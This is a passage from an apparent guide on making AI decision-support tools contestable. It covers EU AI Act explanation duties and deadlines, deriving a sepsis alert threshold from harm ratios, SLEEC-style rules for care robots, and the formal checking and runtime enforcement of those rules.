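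The consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a sound aim, but Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, not to a new decision. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the article is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR right overshadows it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. But it does not require the decision to be solely automated. In safety-critical work a person nearly always takes part in the decision, and the GDPR right is weakest in such cases.

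### Dates, and systems already on the market

Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those classed as high-risk under Annex I. The Omnibus attributes the delay to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's requirements can be limited. Medical devices are covered by these product laws, so the duties that apply to the sepsis tool may be reduced.

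It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as its starting date. The Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter, so on its face the right already applies. Yet the Omnibus also postponed Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. In addition, Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules applied, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. The better reading is probably that people cannot rely on Article 86 before December 2027, but a deployer would be unwise to refuse every request until then on that basis.

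Under the Omnibus, the exemption for existing systems also covers new units of the same type and model, as long as the provider lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date and the design stays unchanged. A hospital could buy the invented sepsis tool in 2029 without Articles 13 and 14 applying to it, because the supplier sold the first copy in 2027. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a lawyer would need to assess whether that includes a particular public hospital.

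This rule works against contestability because it gives suppliers a reason to refuse major redesigns. If a nurse's challenge exposes a fault that only a major redesign would fix, the redesign would bring the supplier under the full requirements. The hospital can protect itself by requiring the supplier, in the purchase contract, to meet Articles 13 and 14 from the start.

### The United Kingdom, US medical software and European aviation

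The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Organisations have more freedom than before to automate significant decisions, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Parliament kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, so the change gives hospitals much less freedom than lenders.

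In the United States, clinical software does not count as a medical device if it meets all four conditions in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth condition is the clause on independent review that Kluttz and colleagues quote.

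The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained these conditions in guidance in 2022. It listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a device, partly because urgent decisions leave little time for review. The FDA relaxed the guidance in January 2026, for instance for software that offers a single recommendation when only one makes clinical sense, but urgency still counts against an exemption. The invented sepsis tool would probably be a device in the United States, even if its screen showed every reading behind the score. The supplier would then have to consider whether later changes to the model also need the FDA's approval.

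In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It includes objectives for explanations to users such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Developers should work out which outputs need an explanation and present it clearly, in detail that suits the task and the user's expertise, and while the user can still act on it. Separate objectives cover the information that engineers and accident investigators need. An air traffic controller with eight seconds to separate two aircraft may be better served by a highlighted flight path than by a list of causes, as long as the full record is kept for investigators.

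EASA's guidance is not legally binding, and the agency began consulting on more detailed specifications in November 2025, so developers should check which text is current. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components.

### What regulation experts say the duties leave open

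In the interview study by Schmude and colleagues, the 14 experts sorted cards and also read about an algorithm that the French family benefits agency uses to detect welfare fraud. They considered what explanation and contestation would mean for the agency and for a fictional claimant whom the system had flagged. The researchers then analysed the transcripts for common themes.

One result was a distinction between descriptive explainability, which is about how the system works technically, and normative explainability, which is about the norms and reasons behind the system's decisions and its use. The researchers also call normative explainability "justifiability", and it includes practical facts such as who is in charge. The participants thought people need the normative kind to start a political debate about a system.

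The instructions required by Article 13 are largely descriptive, and so is the explanation that the Court required in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The "main elements of the decision" in Article 86 might include the reason for a threshold, but the wording does not clearly require that reason. For example, an ambulance service could tell a caller's family that her call scored 18 and that the threshold for an immediate response was 20. The family would then know why the ambulance came late, but not why the service had set the threshold at 20.

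The experts also thought that compliance takes more than following the text. Some feared that the purpose of the rules would get lost as officials turned them into technical standards and national law. One participant admitted that explainability, a principle in earlier EU guidelines, "wasn't really possible 100%". The drafters kept it partly because of its link to contestability.

Most participants knew how people contest decisions in court but were unfamiliar with other channels, such as mediation or an ombudsperson. They regarded collective challenges as more likely than individual ones to change a system, but thought they were underexplored in EU law. Schmude and colleagues recruited only in Europe and published before the Omnibus. Their study is evidence of how some well-placed people understand the rules, but it cannot be used to predict how courts will apply them.

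### Three tools

The invented sepsis tool is high-risk in the EU because it is a medical device, so Articles 13 and 14 should apply from 2 August 2028 unless the exemption for existing systems covers it. The patient has no right to an explanation under Article 86, but could gain one if the hospital used the tool in its emergency department to decide whom doctors see first, because Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply as long as nurses and doctors really make the decisions. Most of the rights in the hospital's own requirements, such as a nurse's right to an answer within two working days, therefore go beyond what these laws require, and staff can rely on them only if the hospital makes them binding on itself.

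Suppose next that a tool listens to emergency calls and suggests a priority, which a dispatcher has twenty seconds to accept or change. Annex III covers it, so Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027, and a caller whom the service ranked too low can ask for an explanation under Article 86. Article 22 is also a serious concern, because dispatchers under such time pressure may accept nearly every suggestion. If their involvement is only nominal, the ambulance service needs a legal basis for automated decisions. A patient having a heart attack could hardly give explicit consent, so the service would need a law that authorises the practice and provides safeguards. It should settle this before buying the tool.

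A third invented tool advises power grid engineers which lines to switch off when others are overloaded. It falls under Annex III only if it is a safety component. The Omnibus narrowed that term to components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used solely for efficiency or convenience does not count, but calling the tool an efficiency aid would not exempt it if bad advice could black out a hospital. As a safety component, the tool would have to meet Articles 13 and 14, which protect the engineers in the control room. Article 86 excludes it, and the GDPR hardly applies to advice on power lines. The GDPR would matter if the tool also used customer records, such as who depends on a ventilator at home, to rank individual households for disconnection. Without such data, a neighbourhood that keeps losing power has no right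 under either law to learn why the tool chose it. Any right to challenge that choice would have to come from the grid operator's own rules or from energy law.

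## Writing down the values and rules behind the advice

A hospital that uses a tool to detect sepsis has to decide how much worse it is to miss a case than to send a nurse to a patient who is well, because no law settles this. It also has to write the decision down so that people can dispute it and check the tool against it. The tool's developers have already made many such judgments, often without noticing, so the first step is to find out what they were.

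### Commitments nobody wrote down

A supplier has to choose what its model predicts. The invented sepsis tool estimates the chance of sepsis within six hours, but the engineers could have made it estimate the chance of death within thirty days. A healthy man of 30 with an early infection might score high on the first measure and low on the second, because he will probably survive. A frail patient with advanced cancer might score the other way round, so the choice affects whom the nurse visits first. Treatment advice raises a similar problem. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* claims that most algorithms recommend whatever best extends the patient's life, although some patients would prefer the treatment that causes the least pain. A patient who sees only the recommendation cannot tell that pain was not a factor.

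The model learns from the records of past patients, and somebody has to label each record as sepsis or not. If the engineers take the labels from the diagnoses that doctors entered at discharge, the model learns to find the cases that doctors recognised. Suppose staff often missed sepsis in patients with dementia, who could not describe their symptoms. Those patients would be labelled as free of sepsis, and the model would learn to give similar patients low scores. If the engineers instead apply fixed criteria to the readings, they will find some of those cases, but they will also label as septic some patients whose fast breathing came from asthma.

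The alert threshold is easy to overlook because software often comes with a default, commonly 50 per cent. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, a study of a model that detects antibiotic-resistant bacteria in wounds, used 0.50 as a neutral reference point for reporting accuracy and noted that this threshold gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. For sepsis, equal weights would treat a missed case as no worse than an unnecessary visit from a nurse, which few clinicians would accept.

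Researchers leave such choices unstated too. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators labelled each paper's goal from its abstract, and their most common label was "underspecified". Abstracts omit detail, but many of the papers the reviewers read more closely also did not make clear whose values they meant or why.

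### Deriving the alert threshold from the harms

A hospital can work out the threshold from the harms it wants to avoid. Let *p* be the probability that a patient will develop sepsis. Let c_FN be the harm of a false negative, which is how much worse the outcome is for a patient with sepsis if the tool raises no alert. Let c_FP be the harm of a false positive, which is how much worse things are if the tool sends a nurse to a patient without sepsis.

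An alert does harm only when the patient does not have sepsis, and silence only when she does. As with the original 20 per cent threshold, alerting is therefore the better choice when *p* × c_FN is greater than (1 − *p*) × c_FP, that is, when

*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the hospital does not have to put an absolute value on a death or on a nurse's time. A ratio of four to one gives the tool's current threshold of 0.20. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* reaches the same figure for a missed cancer and an unnecessary invasive procedure. The cancer doctors might choose a ratio of nine to one, which gives 0.10.

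Among 100 patients with a score of 0.15, 15 will develop sepsis and 85 will not. If the tool alerts staff to all of them, it causes 85 false alarms, which count as 85 units of harm. If it sends no alerts, it misses 15 cases, which count as 60 units at four to one and 135 units at nine to one. A patient with this score therefore gets an alert only under the second ratio, even though the patient and the model are the same in both cases.

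The same calculation can work out a person's values from their threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would agree to a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at his threshold are 0.2 to 0.8. A hospital committee can use the calculation in both directions to check whether its opinions are consistent. For example, if a doctor says that a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary call but wants a call only when the risk reaches 30 per cent, her answers conflict, because a 30 per cent threshold implies a ratio of about 2.3.

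Decision curve analysis, the method behind the biopsy example, also compares whole policies. It calculates each policy's net benefit as TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ), where TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms, *n* the number of patients and *p*ₜ the threshold that expresses the harm ratio. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients in the invented hospital, 100 score above 20 per cent, of whom 40 have sepsis. Another 100 score between 10 and 20 per cent, of whom 15 have sepsis. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent would find 15 more cases and cause 85 more false alarms. If missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the net benefit falls from 25 to about 19 cases per 1,000 patients. If it is nine times as bad, the net benefit rises from about 33 to 39. Nurses who would not want to debate the formula can still say whether finding 15 more cases is worth 85 more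 false alarms.

The derivation depends on three assumptions. The scores must be calibrated, meaning that about 15 in every hundred patients who score 15 per cent develop sepsis. Every false alarm must do the same harm, which is doubtful on a night with fifty of them, because nurses respond more slowly to the fiftieth than to the first. The harms must also be those of the step that the output triggers. An unnecessary alert takes up a few minutes of a nurse's time. If the tool started antibiotics by itself, a false alarm would be more harmful, and the hospital would need a higher threshold for the same disease.

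### From principles to rules

A threshold settles one trade-off, but the hospital also has to decide who receives an alert, how soon, and when the tool should not send one. The SLEEC method, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, turns general principles into rules for decisions like these. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues set out the method in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022), using the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues made it part of a longer process that ends with either deploying or cancelling the system.

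The team first lists the system's capabilities, meaning everything it can detect or do. The dressing robot can recognise speech, judge the user's posture from camera images, open and close the curtains, and call a support team. The list matters because the robot cannot apply a rule about distress unless it can detect distress. A capability can also raise concerns. Townsend and colleagues note that a motion sensor with a camera threatens privacy more than an infrared one.

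Next, the team names the relevant principles. These may come from law, professional codes, ethical theory, religion or custom, and from asking experts and the public. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and not doing harm, and leave them unranked because their importance depends on the situation. They do this step before listing capabilities, whereas Calinescu and colleagues do it after. The order makes little difference, since both processes involve revising earlier steps.

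A principle such as autonomy is too abstract for a machine to detect, so the team looks for a proxy, something concrete that stands in for it. For the dressing robot, the user's spoken assent is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can detect it through speech recognition.

The team can then write a rule that tells the robot to open the curtains when the user asks, which respects autonomy. Somebody objects that the user may be undressed, so the team adds a defeater, a clause that states when a rule does not apply or what to do instead. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. This protects privacy, but a refusal could badly upset the user, so the team adds a second defeater that tells the robot to open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. Beside each defeater, Townsend and colleagues record which principles gain and which lose. The first defeater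 counts for privacy and against autonomy, and the second does the reverse.

This could go on indefinitely, because no list of exceptions covers every situation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) continues the loop until the team has resolved every conflict and the rules are consistent. Townsend and colleagues would stop when further refinement no longer increases confidence in the rule, and they expect some moral conflicts to remain. Their version is more realistic for a hospital, because a committee that waited to resolve every conflict would never approve a rule.

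### The syntax, and three rules for a care robot

Calinescu and colleagues write the rules in a small formal language that stays close to English. In the basic pattern, `when` an event happens and any stated condition is true, `then` the system must respond, if necessary `within` a time limit. Names begin with a capital letter for events, such as a smoke alarm, and with a small letter for measures, which are facts the system can look up, such as whether the user is busy. An `unless` clause adds a defeater. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) also describes an `otherwise` clause, which states what the system must do if it misses the time limit.

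The running example is the ALMI robot, a prototype that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The project team chose its tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The robot helps cook a simple pasta dish and calls for help if the user falls or a fire starts. It has three sample rules.

R1 concerns meals: `when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes`. Its defeater, `unless userOccupied then RemindLater`, postpones the reminder if the user is doing something the robot should not interrupt.

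Rule R2, `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`, has no defeater, so the robot calls for help whether or not the user agrees.

R3 concerns falls. The base rule is `when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. The defeater applies when the user does not assent: `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`. The robot must then refrain from calling for four minutes. Here the team gave the user's autonomy priority over a quick rescue, and anyone who reads the rule can see that and object. (Calinescu and colleagues later found faults in R3, including a conflict with R2.)

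The word "unless" needs care because it can mislead readers about what a rule requires. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) discusses the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Most listeners infer that she will miss the meeting if she is in Rome, but the sentence leaves that open, since she could join remotely. A defeater without a response of its own likewise suspends the rule and puts nothing in its place. For example, Feng and colleagues quote a rule that a medical robot must examine a patient within 30 minutes unless the patient is stressed. If the patient is stressed, that rule requires nothing, not even a later examination.

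When several defeaters ("unless" clauses) apply at once, the last one written takes priority. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that reading each "unless" as a simple "or" leads to inconsistencies when a rule has several defeaters, and links them in a chain instead. The order of the defeaters is therefore also a normative commitment.

### A rule for the invented sepsis tool

The invented hospital might write this rule:

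```
when ScoreUpdated and (riskScore > 20)
then AlertNurse within 1 minutes
  unless sepsisTreatmentStarted then RecordScore
  unless (systolicPressure < 90) then AlertNurse within 1 minutes
  unless comfortCareOnly then RecordScore
```

The base rule applies the principle of preventing harm, with the risk score as its proxy. The first defeater blocks the alert if doctors are already treating the patient for sepsis. The second restores it if that patient's blood pressure drops, because the treatment may be failing. The third blocks the alert for a dying patient who has asked for comfort care only. Because it comes last, it applies even when her blood pressure falls. If the hospital swapped the last two defeaters, a nurse would then get the alert despite the patient's choice. A palliative care nurse might object to both orderings and ask for a message to the palliative team instead, since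 an infection can cause distress that they could relieve.

Writing the rule also shows which data the tool lacks. It reads blood pressure but not the patient's medicine list or care plan, so it cannot check for the other two defeaters. The hospital must either pay to connect the tool to those records or accept the extra alerts.

A rule for advice differs from a rule for a robot because a person has to act on the advice before it has any effect. When the ALMI robot calls for help, help is on its way, but an alert achieves nothing if the nurse is busy with another patient. The hospital therefore also needs a rule for unacknowledged alerts, such as alerting the nurse in charge after ten minutes. If a rule stops the tool from giving advice, the nurse can still call a doctor, so a faulty defeater may do less damage than it would in a robot. However, staff may take the tool's silence as a sign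 that the patient is well. To avoid this, the screen could show which rule suppressed an alert.

The person who acts also needs to know what the advice is based on. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes a rule that a system must explain a change in its own behaviour within two minutes of making it. A rule for the sepsis tool could similarly require every alert to show the readings used to calculate the score.

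### Weights, guidelines and written specifications

Rules like these make exceptions easy to dispute because each exception has its own line. They are less helpful on matters of degree. For example, the number 20 appears in the sepsis rule without a stated reason, so the hospital has to publish the harm ratio next to it.

Some systems rank options by a weighted sum of several aims. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists the chance of survival, quality of life, age and past injustice among the aims that compete when a hospital has too few ventilators. If the weights are public, anyone can argue that one aim deserves more weight, but the effect of the weights in a particular case is harder to see. Suppose the invented hospital ranks patients for its only night doctor by 0.8 × urgency + 0.2 × waiting time, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A patient with an urgency of 0.9 who has just arrived (waiting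 time 0.1) scores 0.74. A patient with an urgency of 0.7 who has waited as long as the scale allows (waiting time 1.0) scores 0.76 and goes first. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object to such sums in the training of language models because a high score on one aim can hide a serious failure on another. They recommend reporting each aim separately and treating some priorities as fixed limits. The hospital could set such a limit by sending the doctor first to anyone whose urgency is above 0.85.

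Changing the weights cannot always produce the result people want. Suppose three alert policies are scored on finding cases early and on letting patients sleep. The first scores 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. With any weights that add up to one, the third policy scores 4 overall and the better of the other two scores at least 5. Nurses who prefer the third policy therefore have to dispute the use of a weighted sum, for instance by demanding a minimum score on each aim.

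Clinical guidelines are easiest to dispute on the evidence, because they normally cite the research behind each recommendation, while the trade-offs are often harder to find. Suppose a guideline tells doctors to consider sepsis in any patient with a possible infection who looks unwell. Two doctors could both follow it and treat the same patient differently, which is often reasonable. But engineers who build the guideline into a tool have to replace "looks unwell" with numbers, which commits the tool to a definition that the guideline's writers never approved.

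Developers of language models also publish specifications that describe in ordinary prose how a model should behave and which considerations take priority. If a hospital used such a model to summarise patients' records, a nurse with no technical training could read the specification and object to a sentence in it, such as an instruction to avoid alarming the reader. She would find it much harder to show that this sentence had affected a particular summary, because the model learned its behaviour in training and does not carry out the document line by line.

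A small test by Bao and colleagues suggests that models can behave very differently from how people want them to. They gave each of four language models 91 invented prompts in which aims conflicted, people legitimately disagreed, or important information was missing. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses fully recognised the problem and handled it suitably. The researchers present the test as a demonstration, not a benchmark, and did not check whether the models followed any published specification. Still, a hospital should not accept a well-written specification as evidence of how a model behaves.

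For the sepsis tool, the most useful combination is a harm ratio for the threshold and rules for the exceptions, with a reference to the guideline that supports each rule. Staff can then dispute a value, an exception or a piece of evidence separately.

### Proxies that miss the principle

Suppose the tool gains access to the list of medicines, and the engineers treat any order for antibiotics as a sign that treatment for sepsis has started. The rule is still sensible and the record is correct, but this proxy is wrong for the 71-year-old woman who had bowel surgery, because she is on routine antibiotics to prevent a wound infection. If she develops sepsis, the first defeater will silence the alert, and staff may not notice until her blood pressure falls.

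Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that rules about privacy do not fully capture respect for privacy. Assent is also an incomplete proxy for autonomy, since a confused or frightened patient may agree to anything. Before approving a proxy, the team can look for a case where the proxy is present without the thing it stands for, such as antibiotics given before surgery. It can also look for a case where the thing is present without the proxy, such as treatment that began in the ambulance and so does not appear in the hospital's records. If the team writes these gaps down beside the rule, a nurse who encounters one can point to the note.

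Measures that look factual may also contain thresholds that someone has to choose, such as how upset a user must be to count as "highly distressed". *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) gives a sample rule with an exception (a "defeater") that depends on whether the emergency level is above L4. A graded scale like this makes the cut-off visible, but someone still has to define the levels. If a learned model estimates the measure, its designers have also balanced false positives against false negatives, and the hospital should ask them for that harm ratio too.

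### Who settles a disagreement

Suppose the ward nurses consider a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, and the cancer doctors consider it nine times as bad. Their views can be averaged in two ways, which give different alert thresholds. Averaging the ratios gives 6.5, which means a threshold of about 13 per cent. Averaging the two groups' thresholds, 20 and 10 per cent, gives 15 per cent. A patient who scores 14 per cent gets an alert only under the first compromise, and neither group supports either threshold. Bao and colleagues make a related criticism of language models trained on averaged preferences, which may end up matching the values of no one in particular.

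It is better to find out first what the disagreement is about. The cancer doctors may simply have different patients, in which case each ward can have its own threshold. The nurses may expect more false alarms than the tool would cause, and a month's trial could settle that. Any disagreement left after that is about values. Townsend and colleagues warn that further discussion may deepen such a disagreement, but argue that consulting the people concerned gives the result legitimacy even without consensus. If nobody can resolve a conflict, they recommend agreeing on a policy for how to proceed. Calinescu and colleagues even count cancelling a project over a lasting disagreement as a good outcome. That is right for a new robot, but a hospital that cancels its sepsis tool goes back to detecting sepsis without it, which has its own harms.

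The rules also depend on who helps write them. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses 233 rules from nine case studies, which eight people wrote. It describes the teams as ethicists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists, safety analysts and engineers. The list includes no patients or carers, although several of the systems were meant for them. The method calls for users to take part, but a hospital has to make sure they do.

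People can take part in a decision without having the authority to make it. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* says that the people who introduce a system should establish the value of its potential harms and benefits. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that the values behind such systems should be explicit and not left to medical professionals alone. These positions are compatible if the hospital makes the decision and is accountable for it, but must consult others and publish its reasons. The supplier should not decide, because it bears neither the harm of a missed case nor the work of a false alarm.

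Patients should have the final say on choices that affect only themselves. The man considering a biopsy can set his own threshold. A patient on the ward can refuse antibiotics or ask for comfort care only, but she cannot set her own alert threshold in the same way, because every extra alert about her takes a nurse away from someone else. The ward's threshold has to be a shared decision, and someone has to be responsible for it. In the invented hospital, the committee's entry might read: "A missed case counts four times as heavily as a false alarm, and nine times on the cancer ward. We consulted nurses, doctors and two former patients. One nurse disagreed because she expects staff to start ignoring alerts at night. We will review the decision in six months, or sooner if one alert in ten takes nurses longer than fifteen minutes to answer."

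## Checking the rules, and the system against them

Before the invented hospital puts its approved rules into use, its engineers need to check whether the rules are sound as a set and, separately, whether the tool follows them. Testing the tool alone is not enough because the rules themselves may be faulty. For instance, if they contradict each other, even a perfectly built tool cannot obey them all.

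### Four faults in a set of rules

Calinescu and colleagues describe four faults to look for. One is a conflict between two rules, which means that no possible system could always obey both. Suppose the invented hospital tries to prevent alert fatigue with a new rule that the tool must not send a nurse another alert for ten minutes after she acknowledges one. If another of her patients scores 35 per cent three minutes later, the tool must alert her within a minute but must also wait another seven minutes.

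A rule is redundant if any system that obeys some other rule also obeys it. Suppose one rule requires the tool to alert the nurse within one minute of any score above 20 per cent. A second rule with the same exceptions that requires an alert within five minutes of any score above 40 per cent adds nothing. Redundancy does no harm by itself, but it may point to a drafting mistake. For example, the committee may have meant the tool to call a doctor at the higher score.

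A set of rules is insufficient if a system could obey all of them and still do something they were meant to prevent. For example, if the hospital's rules require an alert but don't require a follow-up, the tool complies even if nobody answers an alert all night. A set is over-restrictive if it rules out something the system exists to do. If the hospital banned alerts based on blood samples more than an hour old, and its laboratory took ninety minutes to report a result, the tool could never sound an alert.

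### What the two toolchains do

A careful reader can find such faults among three rules, but forty rules make 780 pairs to check. Calinescu and colleagues describe two sets of tools that automate the search.

SLEEC-TK translates rules into tock-CSP, a process algebra, which is a notation for the sequences of events a system may go through. Tock-CSP marks each unit of time with an event called "tock", so it can express deadlines. The model checker FDR then explores the sequences that a pair of rules allows and reports conflicts and redundancies.

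LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set of rules into first-order logic and passes the result to LEGOS, a satisfiability checker, which searches for a course of events that makes a list of statements true together. People have to add concerns, which describe behaviour the system must avoid, and facts about what it must remain able to do. To test for insufficiency, the engineers ask for a course of events in which the system obeys every rule and a concern still comes true. If LEGOS finds one, the rules have a gap. To test for over-restrictiveness, they ask for one in which the system obeys every rule and achieves its purpose. If none exists, the rules are too restrictive. For several kinds of fault, the tool translates its proof back into the rule language, so that lawyers or nurses can see which rules caused the problem.

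Checking rules in pairs can miss a conflict among three. Suppose one rule requires the tool to alert somebody within a minute, another allows alerts only to the patient's own nurse, and a third forbids alerts to nurses on a break. When the patient's nurse is on a break, the tool can satisfy any two of these rules but not all three. The hospital therefore needs to check the whole set together.

LEGOS can test only for concerns that somebody thought to write down. Neither toolchain has any information about what the names in a rule stand for. Both treat `sepsisTreatmentStarted` as a true-or-false value, so they cannot reveal that routine antibiotics after surgery would make it true.

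### A fall, a fire and a person who cannot answer

The rules for the ALMI care robot contain two of these faults. R2 requires the robot to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. R3 requires a call within four minutes of a fall, but forbids any call for four minutes if the user does not assent.

Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. R2 requires a call by minute 3, and R3 forbids one until minute 4. The process-algebra check reveals this conflict. The same thing happens whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds later, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still meet its deadline. (These figures follow the table of rules that Calinescu and colleagues give, where the ban lasts four minutes. Their prose says three.)

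LEGOS finds that R3 is also over-restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 forbids the robot from calling for help. The ban ends after four minutes, but no rule then requires a call, so the robot could leave the person on the floor without breaking any rule.

Calinescu and colleagues repair both faults in a new version, R3'. The robot must still call within four minutes of a fall, but the exception is narrower and the ban is shorter:

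```
unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

The robot now needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. If the user is unconscious, `userResponsive` is false, the exception does not apply, and the robot must call within four minutes.

A check by hand confirms that the original clash with R2 is gone. If a conscious user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, the ban ends at minute 1. An alarm at minute *t* sets a deadline of *t* + 2, which is never earlier than minute 2, so the robot always has at least one minute to call.

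The order of events still matters. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0, so the deadline is minute 2. At minute 1.5, before the robot has called, the user falls and refuses help. The new ban lasts until minute 2.5, and the robot misses the deadline. A robot that calls as soon as the rules permit will avoid this, so R2 and R3' no longer conflict by the definition above. But R2 allows the delay, and an engineer who relied on that could build a robot that ends up unable to obey both rules. On a literal reading, a robot that reported the same fall every fifty seconds would also restart the ban each time. Calinescu and colleagues give a smoke alarm priority over the ban when they describe the running robot. That would solve both problems, but R3' does not state this priority, so the people who approve the rules would not see it.

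The repair also changes the balance of values. A conscious user who refuses help after a fall is now protected from an unwanted call for only one minute, even when there is no fire. A rule that lifted the ban when an alarm sounded would have removed the conflict and kept the four-minute ban the rest of the time. A model checker can confirm that either version is consistent, but users and carers should choose between them.

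### Checking the design against the rules

Engineers can check whether a robot's design complies with the rules before they build anything. They draw the robot's control logic in RoboChart, a diagram language, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP. A model checker then compares the design's possible behaviour with the rules. If the design can break a rule, the model checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that ends in a violation.

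Calinescu and colleagues give an example in which the engineers accidentally designed the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when the user falls, and the counterexample continues:

```
HumanOnFloor, tock, tock, tock, AbandonFetchingIngredients,
tock, tock, humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport
```

Each tock stands for a minute. Five minutes pass between the fall and the call, but R3 allows four. The user assents, so R3' would have set the same limit. The engineers can see from the sequence that the robot spent three of the five minutes on the ingredients.

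The invented sepsis tool could contain a similar mistake. Suppose it takes four seconds to compute each patient's score on a ward of 30, and sends the alerts only after computing all the scores. The first patient's alert would then arrive almost two minutes after her score, although the rule allows one minute. Tests with a single practice patient would not reveal the delay.

Checking the design does not detect code that departs from it, although engineers can reduce this risk by generating the code from the checked diagram. It also does not detect errors of perception. If the camera misses a fall, the event `HumanOnFloor` never occurs, and the robot complies with R3 by doing nothing. Similarly, the sepsis tool complies with its alert rule when it gives a patient with sepsis a score of 14 per cent. The hospital has to test the scores' accuracy separately, on the records of real patients.

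### Enforcing the rules while the system runs

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes an enforcer, a program that checks a system against rules while it is working. The enforcer wraps around the system, monitors it, and changes its behaviour when a rule requires something else. It runs a formal model of the rules alongside the system. The researchers used it on a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes follow diet and exercise programmes in a rehabilitation centre. They report that it enforced the rules with negligible delay, both in simulation and on a real robot.

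One of the robot's nine rules covers exercise sessions. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise. If she did too few repetitions, it encourages her instead. If it has already encouraged her, it asks her on its screen how she is and what she would like to do. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The researchers explain that checking for a physical problem only after encouraging the patient avoids needless interruptions. The robot would therefore first encourage a patient to carry on even if she had stopped because her knee hurt. They add that the robot's main program, not these rules, should deal with severe problems. A physiotherapist might still object to the order of these steps, which the enforcer would apply exactly as written.

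The rules are separate from the rest of the software, so engineers can add or remove one without rebuilding the system. This helps contestability, because a hospital that accepts a challenge to a rule can change the rule without retraining the model. But a new rule can conflict with the old ones, so the hospital should recheck the whole set before loading the new rule.

On the invented sepsis tool, an enforcer could send an alert that the software had wrongly held back, or suppress one about a patient who has chosen comfort care only. To do this correctly, it needs current information. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a machine makes decisions in fractions of a second, so engineers have to choose how often to refresh each fact. If the tool read care plans only at midnight, and a patient decided at noon that she wanted full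 treatment again, the enforcer would keep suppressing her alerts for twelve hours. The hospital also has to decide what happens if the enforcer crashes, and letting all alerts through is safer than blocking them.

### Checking a black box from outside

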